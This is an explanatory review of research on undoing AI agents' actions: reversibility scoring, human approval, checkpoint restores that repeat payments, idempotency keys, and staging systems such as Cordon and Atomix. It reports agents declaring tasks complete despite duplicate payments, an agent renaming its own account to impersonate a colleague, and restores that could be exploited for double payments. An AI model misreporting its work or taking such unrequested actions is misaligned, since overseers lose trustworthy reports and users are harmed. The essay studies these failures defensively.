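In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can sort an agent's tool calls into these classes before they run. A person first writes down how to undo the effects of each tool that changes something. Each entry may name an exact inverse, an undo that works under a stated condition, or a compensation with a certain loss, such as a cancellation fee. It can also record that the tool uses up something irreplaceable or has an outside effect, such as sending an email.

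Before each such call, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, then searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the new call. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry, and a compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), so a compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81. Irreversible steps score 0. The sequence's score is the lowest of its step scores, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

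Kang and colleagues ran six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each setting, with and without POLAR. With POLAR, the average reward, roughly the share of tasks done correctly, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The gains were clearest for weaker models on the airline tasks, where the average reward for the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46. On the shop tasks, the average reward for the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

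The fall may have happened because POLAR blocked actions that customers legitimately ask for. In the shop, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because their entries listed outside effects. Someone who returns a pair of shoes wants a lasting effect, so an action can be both irreversible and correct. Across all the tests, POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 833 of them for outside effects and nearly all the others because it found no way to undo them. Nobody labelled which calls would have done harm, so the share of mistaken blocks is unknown.

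It is also unclear whether the classification caused the gains. Kang and colleagues tested a variant for the airline in which POLAR could use only exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak model may make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all changes improves its score.

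The result also depends on what a person wrote down and where they set the limit. In a separate analysis of logged airline decisions where POLAR had found at least one way to undo the call, only 37% had one that met the 0.80 limit, while all had one that met a limit of 0.50. A missing entry can be worse than a badly chosen limit, because POLAR may approve a call if its author listed a way to undo it but forgot that it also sends an email. POLAR also doesn't run the undo sequence to check that it works.

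### Asking a person first

Instead of blocking an irreversible action, a system can ask a person to decide. Microsoft recommends human review for steps that are ambiguous or have a high impact, and for decisions that belong to the customer. For example, a traveller with three flights but no hotel room should decide whether to cancel the flights or accept another hotel.

The more actions an agent takes, the more attention approval requires from reviewers. If a reviewer needs one minute to compare a refund with the order, checking the 100 refunds that the invented shop's agent makes in an hour takes 100 minutes, so the shop needs two reviewers. During the six-hour fault, they would together spend ten hours checking 600 refunds to prevent at most $2,400 of overpayments. They would spend just as long every day without a fault, and after hundreds of correct refunds they would probably start to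 approve without looking closely.

Asking a person to approve only risky actions reduces the work, but perhaps by less than one would hope. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls in about 2,700 attempted runs. If it had asked a person about each one instead, that person would have answered about 65 questions per 100 runs, although some were probably repeated attempts at the same call. A limit based on value can miss errors in smaller transactions. If the shop reviewed only refunds above $200, it would miss a $70 refund that should have been $30.

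An approval also offers little protection if the person doesn't know what they are approving. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that asks the customer to confirm, but they report no verified results for it. This version skips the question if the customer's recent messages contain a word it treats as consent, and those words include "ok" and "please". A customer who writes "please check my booking" could therefore approve a change without knowing it. A useful request would state the effect and how much time there will be to reverse it, for example: "This deletes the live database and all backups stored with it, immediately."

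A company needs fewer approvals for actions it can make reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, needs no one's attention unless something goes wrong, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem within those 48 hours. If the shop had held every refund for one hour, at 15:00 it could have stopped only the previous hour's errors, which were about 10 of the 60 overpayments, or $400.

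### Sorting the refund agent's effects

| Effect at 15:00 | Class | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| 600 entries in the company database | Reversible | Restore the 09:00 snapshot, though the entries are true records of payments and should stay |
| 60 overpayments of $40 | Compensatable | Ask the customers to repay, and write off what they don't |
| Wrong amounts in 60 emails | Compensatable | Send a correction |
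| What customers did after reading those emails | Irreversible | Apologise, and perhaps let them keep the money |
| Wrong notes in the agent's memory | Reversible, if the shop can find them or has an earlier copy | Remove them before the agent uses them again |
| The smaller model's training | Reversible, if nobody has used the model yet | Discard the model and keep the previous version |

The 540 correct refunds and their emails don't need to be undone. For the overpayments, the shop has to decide whether compensation is worth the effort. If staff spend 15 minutes trying to recover each $40, and half the customers pay, the shop gets back $1,200 for 15 hours of work and annoys 60 customers. Many shops would write off the money and send only the correction.

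Several of these effects were easier to undo earlier in the day. At 09:10 the first overpayments might still have been pending, and if so, the shop could have cancelled them before the money left. The smaller model did not exist until noon, so there was no need to discard it before then.

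## Why can restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint repeat the damage?

Besides dealing with the overpayments, the shop has to get its refund agent working again. It could restore the agent to a checkpoint saved at 09:00, but that was before the agent made any of the 600 refunds, so the restored state would have no record of them. If the customers' requests go through the agent again and the payment system accepts each refund, the shop pays all 600 customers a second time.

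The restored agent could also make the same mistakes as before. A restore removes the agent's record of what it did, but not necessarily the cause of its errors. Duplicated actions and repeated mistakes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Messages that a restore cannot recall

Duplicated actions are a form of the output commit problem in distributed systems, where several computers share a job. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that the computers inside a system can roll back together to a state in which none of them has received a message that its sender has not yet sent. This rollback can't undo effects outside the system, such as a cash machine's payment to a customer.

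The usual solution treats the output as final and makes sure that the program can always get back to the state in which it produced that output. Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini published such a method in 1985. The patent on it, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes roughly these steps:

1. The system saves checkpoints from time to time and logs the messages each program receives.
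2. It holds back any output to the outside world until the log contains every message that led to that output.
3. After a crash, it loads a checkpoint and gives the program the logged messages again, in their original order.
4. The program repeats its calculations and returns to the state it was in when it produced the output. If it sends other programs the same messages again on the way, the system identifies the duplicates by their sequence numbers and deletes them.

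Recovery therefore restores the checkpoint and reruns the program past everything the outside world has already seen. This works only if the program does the same thing the second time, which the patent calls "repeatable execution". Elnozahy and colleagues allow for chance events, such as the arrival of a message, as long as the system can identify each one and log enough to replay it.

A language model can reply differently each time it is called. A harness could log every reply and reuse it after a crash, but not all agent frameworks, the ready-made software for building agents, work that way. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints for agents. One of them, LangGraph, saves the conversation and the agent's progress after each step. When a user restores an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph runs all the later steps again, including the calls to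 the model and to tools. CrewAI skips tasks that the checkpoint records as complete, but it can't skip a task that finished after the checkpoint was saved. E2B offers the most thorough kind of checkpoint, a copy of a whole virtual machine with its files, memory and running programs. The copy doesn't include anything outside the machine, such as the bank's ledger or the customer's inbox.

Restoring only part of the agent's own state, as some systems do, can also cause problems. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it passed. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the later conversation, the agent still has a genuine scan result for the cleaned files and may release the infected project as verified.

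### How a $500 transfer becomes $1,000

Ordinary software prevents duplicate actions with an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. For example, a program that charges a card attaches a unique key to the request. If it gets no answer, it sends the request again with the same key. The payment company finds the key in its records and returns the result of the original charge instead of charging the card again. The program can safely repeat the request as long as the key stays the same.

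An agent that has gone back to a checkpoint may not use the same key, because the model composes the request afresh. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the transfer, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The reply is malformed, and the agent crashes.
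4. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent, whose state no longer contains the transfer, generates a new reference number and sends $500 again.
6. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and treats the request as new. Bob now has $1,000.

Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because each has its own reference. Making the model less random doesn't reliably help. Zheng and colleagues point out that even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, small hardware rounding differences can change the model's text.

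A test of the example used Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 without a restore did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but we can't infer much from it about how often they happen in practice. The checkpoint always came just before the payment, so the restored agent always had a payment left to make. The test also covered only one model, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%.

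Zheng and colleagues also looked for similar problems in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found at least 45 reports, covering all 12. CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, and n8n users reported repeated charges. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that the framework reruns steps and said this would be hard to fix. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. However, many of these reports are about ordinary retries or calls that ran twice after an approval, so restoring a checkpoint is one of several causes of this widespread problem.

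*ACRFence* proposes recording every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers, and compare those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call matched an old one, the software would return the old result without running the call. If it differed, the software would block it until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or evaluated this. The comparison is also difficult, because a second $500 transfer to Bob could be an accidental repeat or another instalment of rent.

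Both Zheng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues warn that people could exploit restores deliberately, to obtain a second payment or reuse an approval.

### When only the confirmation goes missing

An agent can duplicate an action even without being restored. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent gets only an error message and can't tell whether the bank made the payment, so it may pay again. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before the payment doesn't even have the error message to suggest that it should check. Experiments on lost confirmations therefore probably understate the difficulty of restarting from a checkpoint.

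Sah and colleagues ran such an experiment with UndoBench. Each trial was a pair of runs of the same task from the same starting conditions, one undisturbed and one in which the confirmation of a completed action got lost. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't have done the task anyway. The main measure, conditional recovery, is

P(success with the fault | success without the fault).

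The main study used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 12 tasks such as renewing a subscription or wiring money abroad. In 2,880 pairs of runs, the agents succeeded in 83.54% of the undisturbed runs. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases they could otherwise complete, averaged over three recovery methods. The simplest method, a rule that resends a failed call up to three times, caused duplicate effects in 53.33% of its 960 trials.

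In another method, the software attached an idempotency key to every request that changed something. Conditional recovery was 53.49%, compared with 42.77% for simple resending, but the difference across 12 tasks was too uncertain to count as established. The keys had limited effect because only three of the 12 simulated services checked them. On those three, recovery was 100% and there were no duplicates.

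Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two more capable models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Conditional recovery was 33.20% when most services ignored the keys. It rose to 97.24% when every service removed duplicates, and no duplicates occurred. This is the study's fairest comparison because only the services changed. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool.

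Recovery also depends on when the failure happens. For four multi-step tasks, Sah and colleagues also cut the connection before the change began or while it was half complete. The percentages below are conditional recovery for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

| Method | Failure before the change | Failure during the change | Failure after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Resend with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
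| Check first, then resend if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Resending a request is harmless if nothing has happened yet. If a change is half complete, an idempotency key doesn't help, because it only identifies the request and can't repair an unfinished job. In one task, the interrupted command left a lock file that made every later attempt fail. Checking the current state first worked for only one of the four half-finished tasks. In that task, the agent could see that a new service was already running and only needed traffic directed to it.

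### What checking first can settle

In UndoBench, the more capable models caused as many duplicates as the small ones when the software re-sent their calls. A fixed rule controlled the resending, so the models had little chance to use their judgment. Li (2026) gave models that chance in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. The study's benchmark, Limbo, has 12 kinds of fault and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Nine models completed a total of 25,930 runs.

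When the confirmation of an action was lost, the six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs. Checking first can therefore replace idempotency keys for this fault, provided nothing resends the request before the model sees the error. When Li added a standard layer of automatic retries beneath four of the models, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

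The frontier models did much worse when checking before a retry couldn't prevent a duplicate. In some runs, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the agent found nothing when it checked. In 56% of these runs, the agent sent the request again and both went through, with rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In other runs, the network delivered one request twice and reported success, so the agent had no reason to check. The duplicate rate in these runs was 74%, and it was almost the same for every frontier model.

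Li proves that better judgment can't fully solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent sends a request without a key and receives a timeout error at time *t*. In one case the service never carries out the request. In another, it does so at *t* + δ. Let λ be the delay before a completed action shows up in a search. If the agent always completes the task within a time *T* in the first case, it must send the request again by *t* + *T*. But if

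δ > *T* + λ,

everything the agent can observe up to that moment is the same in both cases. It therefore resends in the second case too, and the action happens twice.

The proof allows two exceptions. In the first, the service guarantees that it will never act on a request later than some limit Δ, so the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Few services state such a limit. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour prevented them in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

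The agent can also stop and ask a person who can find out whether the action already happened. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, frontier models did this in 87% of the affected runs and duplicated 13% of the actions. With a reliable, up-to-date search, they duplicated 28%, because they took an empty result as proof that the action had not happened and would not happen later.

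Real duplicate rates may be higher than those in the tests, because every task told the agent to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates on faults that checking could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models. Duplicates may also go unnoticed for a long time. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so a person reading that report would have no reason to look for a second payment.

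### Who should keep the key?

Idempotency keys prevented most of the duplicates that the models' own judgment did not. Li changed the simulated services so that every request that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, and left everything else the same. The four models tested attached a key in 98% of runs without a reminder, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agent reused its original key in 432 retries after a late request, and none of these caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

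This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who argue that agents inevitably defeat such checks, but Li's agents still had their first request in context and could copy the key from it. In the $500 example, the restore had erased the agent's first request. Keys can survive a restore if the harness creates them, saves them outside the state being restored and attaches them to requests. Li likewise recommends that the harness assign one fixed key to each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies.

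*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives another reason not to leave the choice to the model. The researchers showed models a timeout, the correct key, a wrong key and a clear explanation of how keys worked. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the wrong one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The results show that a label can outweigh clear instructions for some models, but the test covered four invented software tasks and wordings the researchers had picked, so it doesn't show how often such confusion occurs.

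Liu and colleagues also say that a retry is justified in only two cases. Either the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key will have no further effect, or there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An empty search result doesn't establish either condition. The guarantee can also expire. In their test, the service stored keys for 24 hours, so even the right key may not prevent a duplicate if someone restores an agent from last week's checkpoint.

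A harness still has to decide which requests count as the same action. Sah and colleagues computed each key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so identical requests always received the same key. But if the restored agent rewords an email, the key changes and the customer gets both versions. If a customer is owed two $20 refunds in the same task, the requests share a key and the customer gets only one.

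The refund agent could use the order number as the key if each order allowed only one refund. After a restore, the payment system then wouldn't repeat the 540 correct refunds. But suppose someone has fixed the fault, and the agent now requests $25 for one of the 60 overpaid orders, on which it had paid $65. Li's simulated billing service follows Stripe's rules, which reject a known key if the amount has changed. Under those rules, the customer wouldn't be paid twice but would still have the extra $40, so the shop would need compensation for the original overpayment.

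### A prevented duplicate can leave the outcome unknown

A system that prevents every duplicate action may still not know whether an action took effect before a crash. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing an agent's software just after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. The full version of the software recorded each action before sending it, used keys that the receiving system checked, and after a crash checked with that system whether the action had happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, the full version caused no duplicates, while simpler versions without these protections caused 117.

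Xu then switched off only the reconciliation. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. With reconciliation, it could every time. Without it, the refund agent would be unable to tell a customer whether the money was on its way. An agent also can't safely continue a task if the next step depends on whether the action took place.

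These protections slowed the software down. The full version completed about three actions per second on a Windows computer, compared with 21 for the simplest version, and the ratio on Linux was similar. The full version also marked an action as complete only if it could save evidence of the action. When Xu caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, though the software might otherwise have finished them.

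The experiment is less a test of agents than its title suggests. Xu collected 96 model replies beforehand and used the same ones in every trial, so no model composed a new request after a crash, and the keys stayed the same by design. Each test ran on one computer, with a receiving system that Xu had built to answer queries about past actions. The results show why keys and reconciliation serve different purposes, but a bank or an email provider may not answer such queries as clearly.

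### When the restored agent makes the same mistake

Keys and logs protect an agent that was working correctly when something interrupted it. If the agent itself was wrong, restoring it faithfully can bring the error back. Suppose the shop's harness had logged every model reply and replayed them all after a restore. The agent would send 600 identical requests, which the payment system would refuse as duplicates, but it would also return to its state at 15:00, with 60 wrong amounts in its records and the fault still in place. The agent should therefore repeat its earlier decisions after a crash but make different ones after a mistake.

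Going back and letting the model decide again is therefore sometimes the better choice, but it doesn't always remove the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems working mainly on research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and considered whether restoring the agent's own state to just before it would have been enough.

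Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again. The other four had errors in state that several agents shared, which restoring one agent doesn't fix. In 13 runs the fault was present from the start, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled or different task. Restarting the agents that received it would not have given them the original task.

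Finding the right checkpoint would also have been difficult. In most of the runs studied, the fault occurred early, typically 18% of the way through, and another 67% of the run passed before the failure showed. In a 50-step run, the fault would occur at about step 9 and the failure would show at about step 42. A checkpoint from step 40 would restore an agent that had already been working from a false assumption for about 30 steps.

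In 68 runs, information that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, but in 60 of them no agent acted on it. Agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded to a problem in 34 runs, but never completely removed the error. They typically changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem soon returned. Restoring an agent without removing that assumption is likely to lead to the same failure.

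Wang and colleagues describe another run, from a simulated software company, with both kinds of damage. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent would end the waiting, but the account would still have the wrong name. If the restored agent searched for Alex Turner, it might find its own account, which would make the second attempt harder than the first.

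The figure of 35 out of 95 is a rough estimate. A language model, Claude, classified the runs, and no person checked its judgments on whether a restore would have worked. On 88 runs that people had previously labelled, the model placed the origin of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. The model and the human labels measured slightly different things, so this isn't an error rate, but it leaves room for doubt. Nobody restored the agents and ran them again. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so the agents in some of the 56 runs might have chosen a better plan the second time, and those in some of the 35 might have repeated their mistake.

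The sample also leaves out most of the damage that makes restoring dangerous. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents answered questions or wrote programs in closed test environments and changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so only wrong answers had to be discarded. Restoring the agent alone would probably suffice less often for agents that make payments or send emails, because the payments and emails would remain even when restoring removed their cause.

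Restarting the agent from the 09:00 checkpoint makes sense only after the shop has found out why it overpaid. If the cause was a badly worded refund rule in the agent's instructions, the checkpoint contains the same rule, and the agent will start overpaying again with the next customer. The agent also needs a list of the 600 refunds it has already made. That list is in the company database, so the shop should restore the agent without rolling back the database.

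## How do systems built to undo agents' actions work?

To restore the refund agent without rolling back the shop's database, the shop would need software that handles the two separately. Few published systems can roll back anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what resources it required.

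The shortage is probably real, because Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, permissions and deletion. But they describe their counts as estimates, and the 27 works cover three different kinds of rollback.

Four systems from 2026 come with measurements. Cordon and Atomix use staging, which holds back external effects until software has checked the whole task. Planarian lets the agent act immediately but keeps the information needed to reverse each action. AgentRewind lets a stuck agent go back to an earlier point and try again.

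### The agentic transaction

Much of this work borrows the all-or-nothing database transaction that Gray described. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's task, defining an agentic transaction as a limited series of steps, each consisting of the model's context, its action and the feedback it received. The transaction commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

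Database transactions have four standard properties, and Sun and colleagues adapt each one to agents:

- *Atomicity:* the effects become visible only after every required step and check has succeeded.
- *Consistency:* the agent may work differently on each run, but the committed result must fit the task and the evidence.
- *Isolation:* agents working at the same time must not spoil each other's results, whether through shared data, notes or prompts.
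- *Durability:* the results, the evidence for them and the recovery records survive a crash, even if the model's context is lost.

Consistency is the hardest to check. A database can enforce a rule that no balance falls below zero, but no such rule establishes that a data analysis answers the question. The agent that Sun and colleagues built for data analysis therefore relies partly on the model's confidence, computed from the average log probability of the *n* tokens (pieces of text) in its output:

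confidence = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

The software computes this score for a piece of code twice, once with the evidence the agent has collected and once without it. If the scores are close, the evidence did little to support the code, and the agent may have to try again. The software keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory and saved files.

The system scored 10.6% better than leading agents, including Claude Code, on data analysis benchmarks. This suggests that checking and discarding intermediate work improves the analysis. The benchmark tasks don't involve payments or emails, so the results are little evidence of how well the system would recover from those.

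### Cordon checks the whole task before release

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that sits between an agent and its tools. They illustrate it with an agent investigating an outage:

1. The agent reads log files that happen to contain an API key, a kind of access token. Cordon records that the logs contain a secret.
2. The agent summarises the failures, and Cordon records that the summary came from those logs.
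3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the problem. Cordon saves it in a "shadow" copy of the files, which the agent can read as if the change were real.
4. The agent writes a Slack message to the engineers on call. Cordon puts the message in an outbox and doesn't send it.
5. Cordon checks the task as a whole. Its records link the secret to the summary and the summary to the message. If the Slack channel isn't authorised to receive the secret, Cordon cancels the message and discards the note. Otherwise it saves the note to the real files and sends the message.

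Each step looks reasonable alone, so a check on single tool calls could miss the problem. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key's exact text could also miss it if the summary contained the key in encoded form.

The rule for committing a transaction *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

Here *C* stands for the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's policy at that moment. *E* is the set of external effects, and *W* and *D* are the files written and deleted. Cordon can commit only if the task satisfies *C*, every external effect is still in the outbox, and it can still undo the file changes. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

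Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as those where a routine command secretly changed a security setting or deleted many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped it in all 45, while versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it afterwards in five and missed it in 26.

That comparison favours Cordon. Its designers wrote the tasks around the kinds of risk its rules cover, so a perfect score is better evidence that the rules work as intended than that they cover what happens in practice. The tasks also paired each of nine types of defence with only five cases, whereas a company would normally use several defences together. Cordon did not reduce the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, so it doesn't seem to work simply by blocking everything.

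The main speed result, a 24.6% to 27.9% reduction in average task time, excludes time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, the average rose 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, in tests where all the actions Cordon held were approved. It fell 7.5% in tests where risky actions were rejected, because rejection ended those tasks early. A company whose agents mostly do harmless work would have fewer tasks end early.

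Chen and colleagues also tested file rollback on five scripted failures, each repeated three times. Cordon discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent's work could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Two common commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, failed in all 15 because they left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command raised the successes to 12 of 15, and the remaining failures involved changed file permissions. Companies that rely on Git to undo an agent's work should test whether their commands remove untracked files and restore file permissions.

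### Atomix waits for earlier work to finish

Staging is more complicated when several agents work on the same records. One agent might cancel an order while another, which read the order a moment earlier, changes its delivery address. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, designed a system for this situation. For an agent booking a holiday, it works as follows:

1. Atomix gives the transaction a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work.
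2. The agent books a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix makes these bookings immediately because it has a way to cancel each one, and it passes the real confirmations to the agent.
3. The agent writes a confirmation email to the customer. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
4. When no calls are still running, the software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, so that nobody can add to it.
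5. Atomix waits until all earlier transactions on the same bookings have finished. It then checks whether any of them changed information the agent had relied on.
6. If nothing has changed, Atomix sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If a step has failed, it deletes the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

To know when earlier work has finished, Atomix keeps a number called a frontier for each resource, such as an order or a hotel booking. The frontier for resource *r* reaches *e* only when every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has finished. If *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that transaction *T* read or changed, and *e*(*T*) is its epoch, then *T* can commit only when

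frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

Suppose the agent cancelling the order has epoch 4 and the agent changing the address has epoch 5. If the second agent is ready first, it has to wait because the order's frontier is still 4. When the cancellation commits, the frontier moves to 5 and the order gets a new version number. Atomix detects that the second agent read the old version, aborts the address change, and has the agent start again from the cancelled order.

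Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix would hold back an email when the task behind it had failed or become outdated. It sent none of 500 such emails and all 500 in a matching set of valid tasks. A system that relied only on compensation sent 400 of the invalid emails, and one that restored a checkpoint and ran the task again sent 200. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the invalid emails.

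On simulated customer service tasks, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. The agent completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix, compared with 7% when it relied on compensation alone. Restoring a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, and a larger comparison of 114 runs at a lower fault rate also found no clear difference between the two methods. Atomix's ability to hold back irreversible effects is therefore a stronger argument for using it than its effect on task completion.

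The software itself adds only about 7 microseconds per step. Waiting for other agents can take longer, but agents working on different orders don't delay each other because Atomix tracks each resource separately. In a test with 64 agents on separate orders, a single lock for all of them caused an average wait of 2.4 seconds, while Atomix caused none. If an agent hangs, later work on the same order has to wait until the coordinating software stops waiting for that agent.

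Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible effects happen together. If it releases a payment and then fails to send an email, the payment stands. It retries the email a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects took place. Only the outside services could provide this guarantee, by agreeing on a shared commit procedure.

### Planarian saves local state and reverses remote calls

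Staging keeps an agent's effects away from the outside world for as long as possible. Planarian, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, developed, lets them happen and prepares to reverse them. The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Calls to outside services pass through a proxy, a program that can inspect and change each request. Suppose the agent is also updating a customer database:

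1. Before a checkpoint, Planarian waits for running calls to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the sandbox, then saves the files and the memory of running programs. Usually it has to copy only what has changed since the last checkpoint.
3. It notes its position in the log of remote calls, say after call 12, and lets the sandbox continue.
4. The agent changes a customer's address in call 13 and changes it again in call 14. For each call, the proxy saves the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched. These steps form one database transaction, so the change can't happen without the information needed to reverse it.
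5. On rollback, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses call 14 and then call 13, restores the files and restarts the programs.
6. It tells the agent which state it is now in and what happened after that checkpoint last time. The agent's earlier conversation stays in its context.

As in a saga, the order of reversal matters. If call 13 changed the customer's address from A to B and call 14 changed it from B to C, reversing call 13 before call 14 would leave the address as B instead of A.

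Guo and colleagues measured the cost on three sets of tasks, saving a checkpoint after each call and rolling back at the end:

| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database | 3% | Not compared |

The overhead is low partly because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, and Planarian can save checkpoints during the wait. Faster models would leave less time for this. The tests replayed tool calls that an agent had made earlier, so they measure the overhead of rollback but not whether agents use it well.

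Tests in three computer games provide some evidence that returning to earlier checkpoints helps agents. Given 100 steps, an agent that could return to an earlier checkpoint scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without that option, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain came from the pauses for saving, which changed the games' timing. An agent that saved checkpoints but couldn't return to them scored higher than one with no checkpoints, but lower than one that could return to them.

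Planarian can reverse remote calls only for databases that use SQL, the standard database language. A developer could add other services by writing code to reverse their calls. Planarian blocks any call it can't reverse, so it would stop the agent from sending a customer any email, mistaken or not. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works with. If a clerk corrected the address after call 14, restoring the old row could erase the correction. Planarian also can't undo what another program did after reading a row.

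SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, also uses compensation, for plans involving several agents. According to the comparison by Guo and colleagues, it covers remote effects but not local files or running programs, and it can only partly restore an earlier state. Mohammadi and colleagues say that it checks whether a plan makes sense, which Atomix leaves to other software, but that it doesn't hold back irreversible effects.

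### When should a system go back?

Planarian makes rollback possible, but a person, the harness or the agent has to decide when to use it. STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, compares the severity of the service's problems before and after a repair and reverts the repair if the severity has increased. This lets the agents try several repairs with less risk of making the service steadily worse.

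The rule works only as well as the measure of severity. If an overloaded service recovered after an agent deleted a queue of unprocessed orders, the alerts would stop and the repair would look successful, even though the orders were gone. STRATUS also needs a way to reverse each repair, so it couldn't restore the orders unless it had kept a copy.

In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent itself decides to go back. The system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time it calls the model. An agent that is stuck asks for a list of up to 80 earlier points, chooses one, and writes a note about what it tried and why that failed. AgentRewind then restores the context and files to that point and adds the note to the context.

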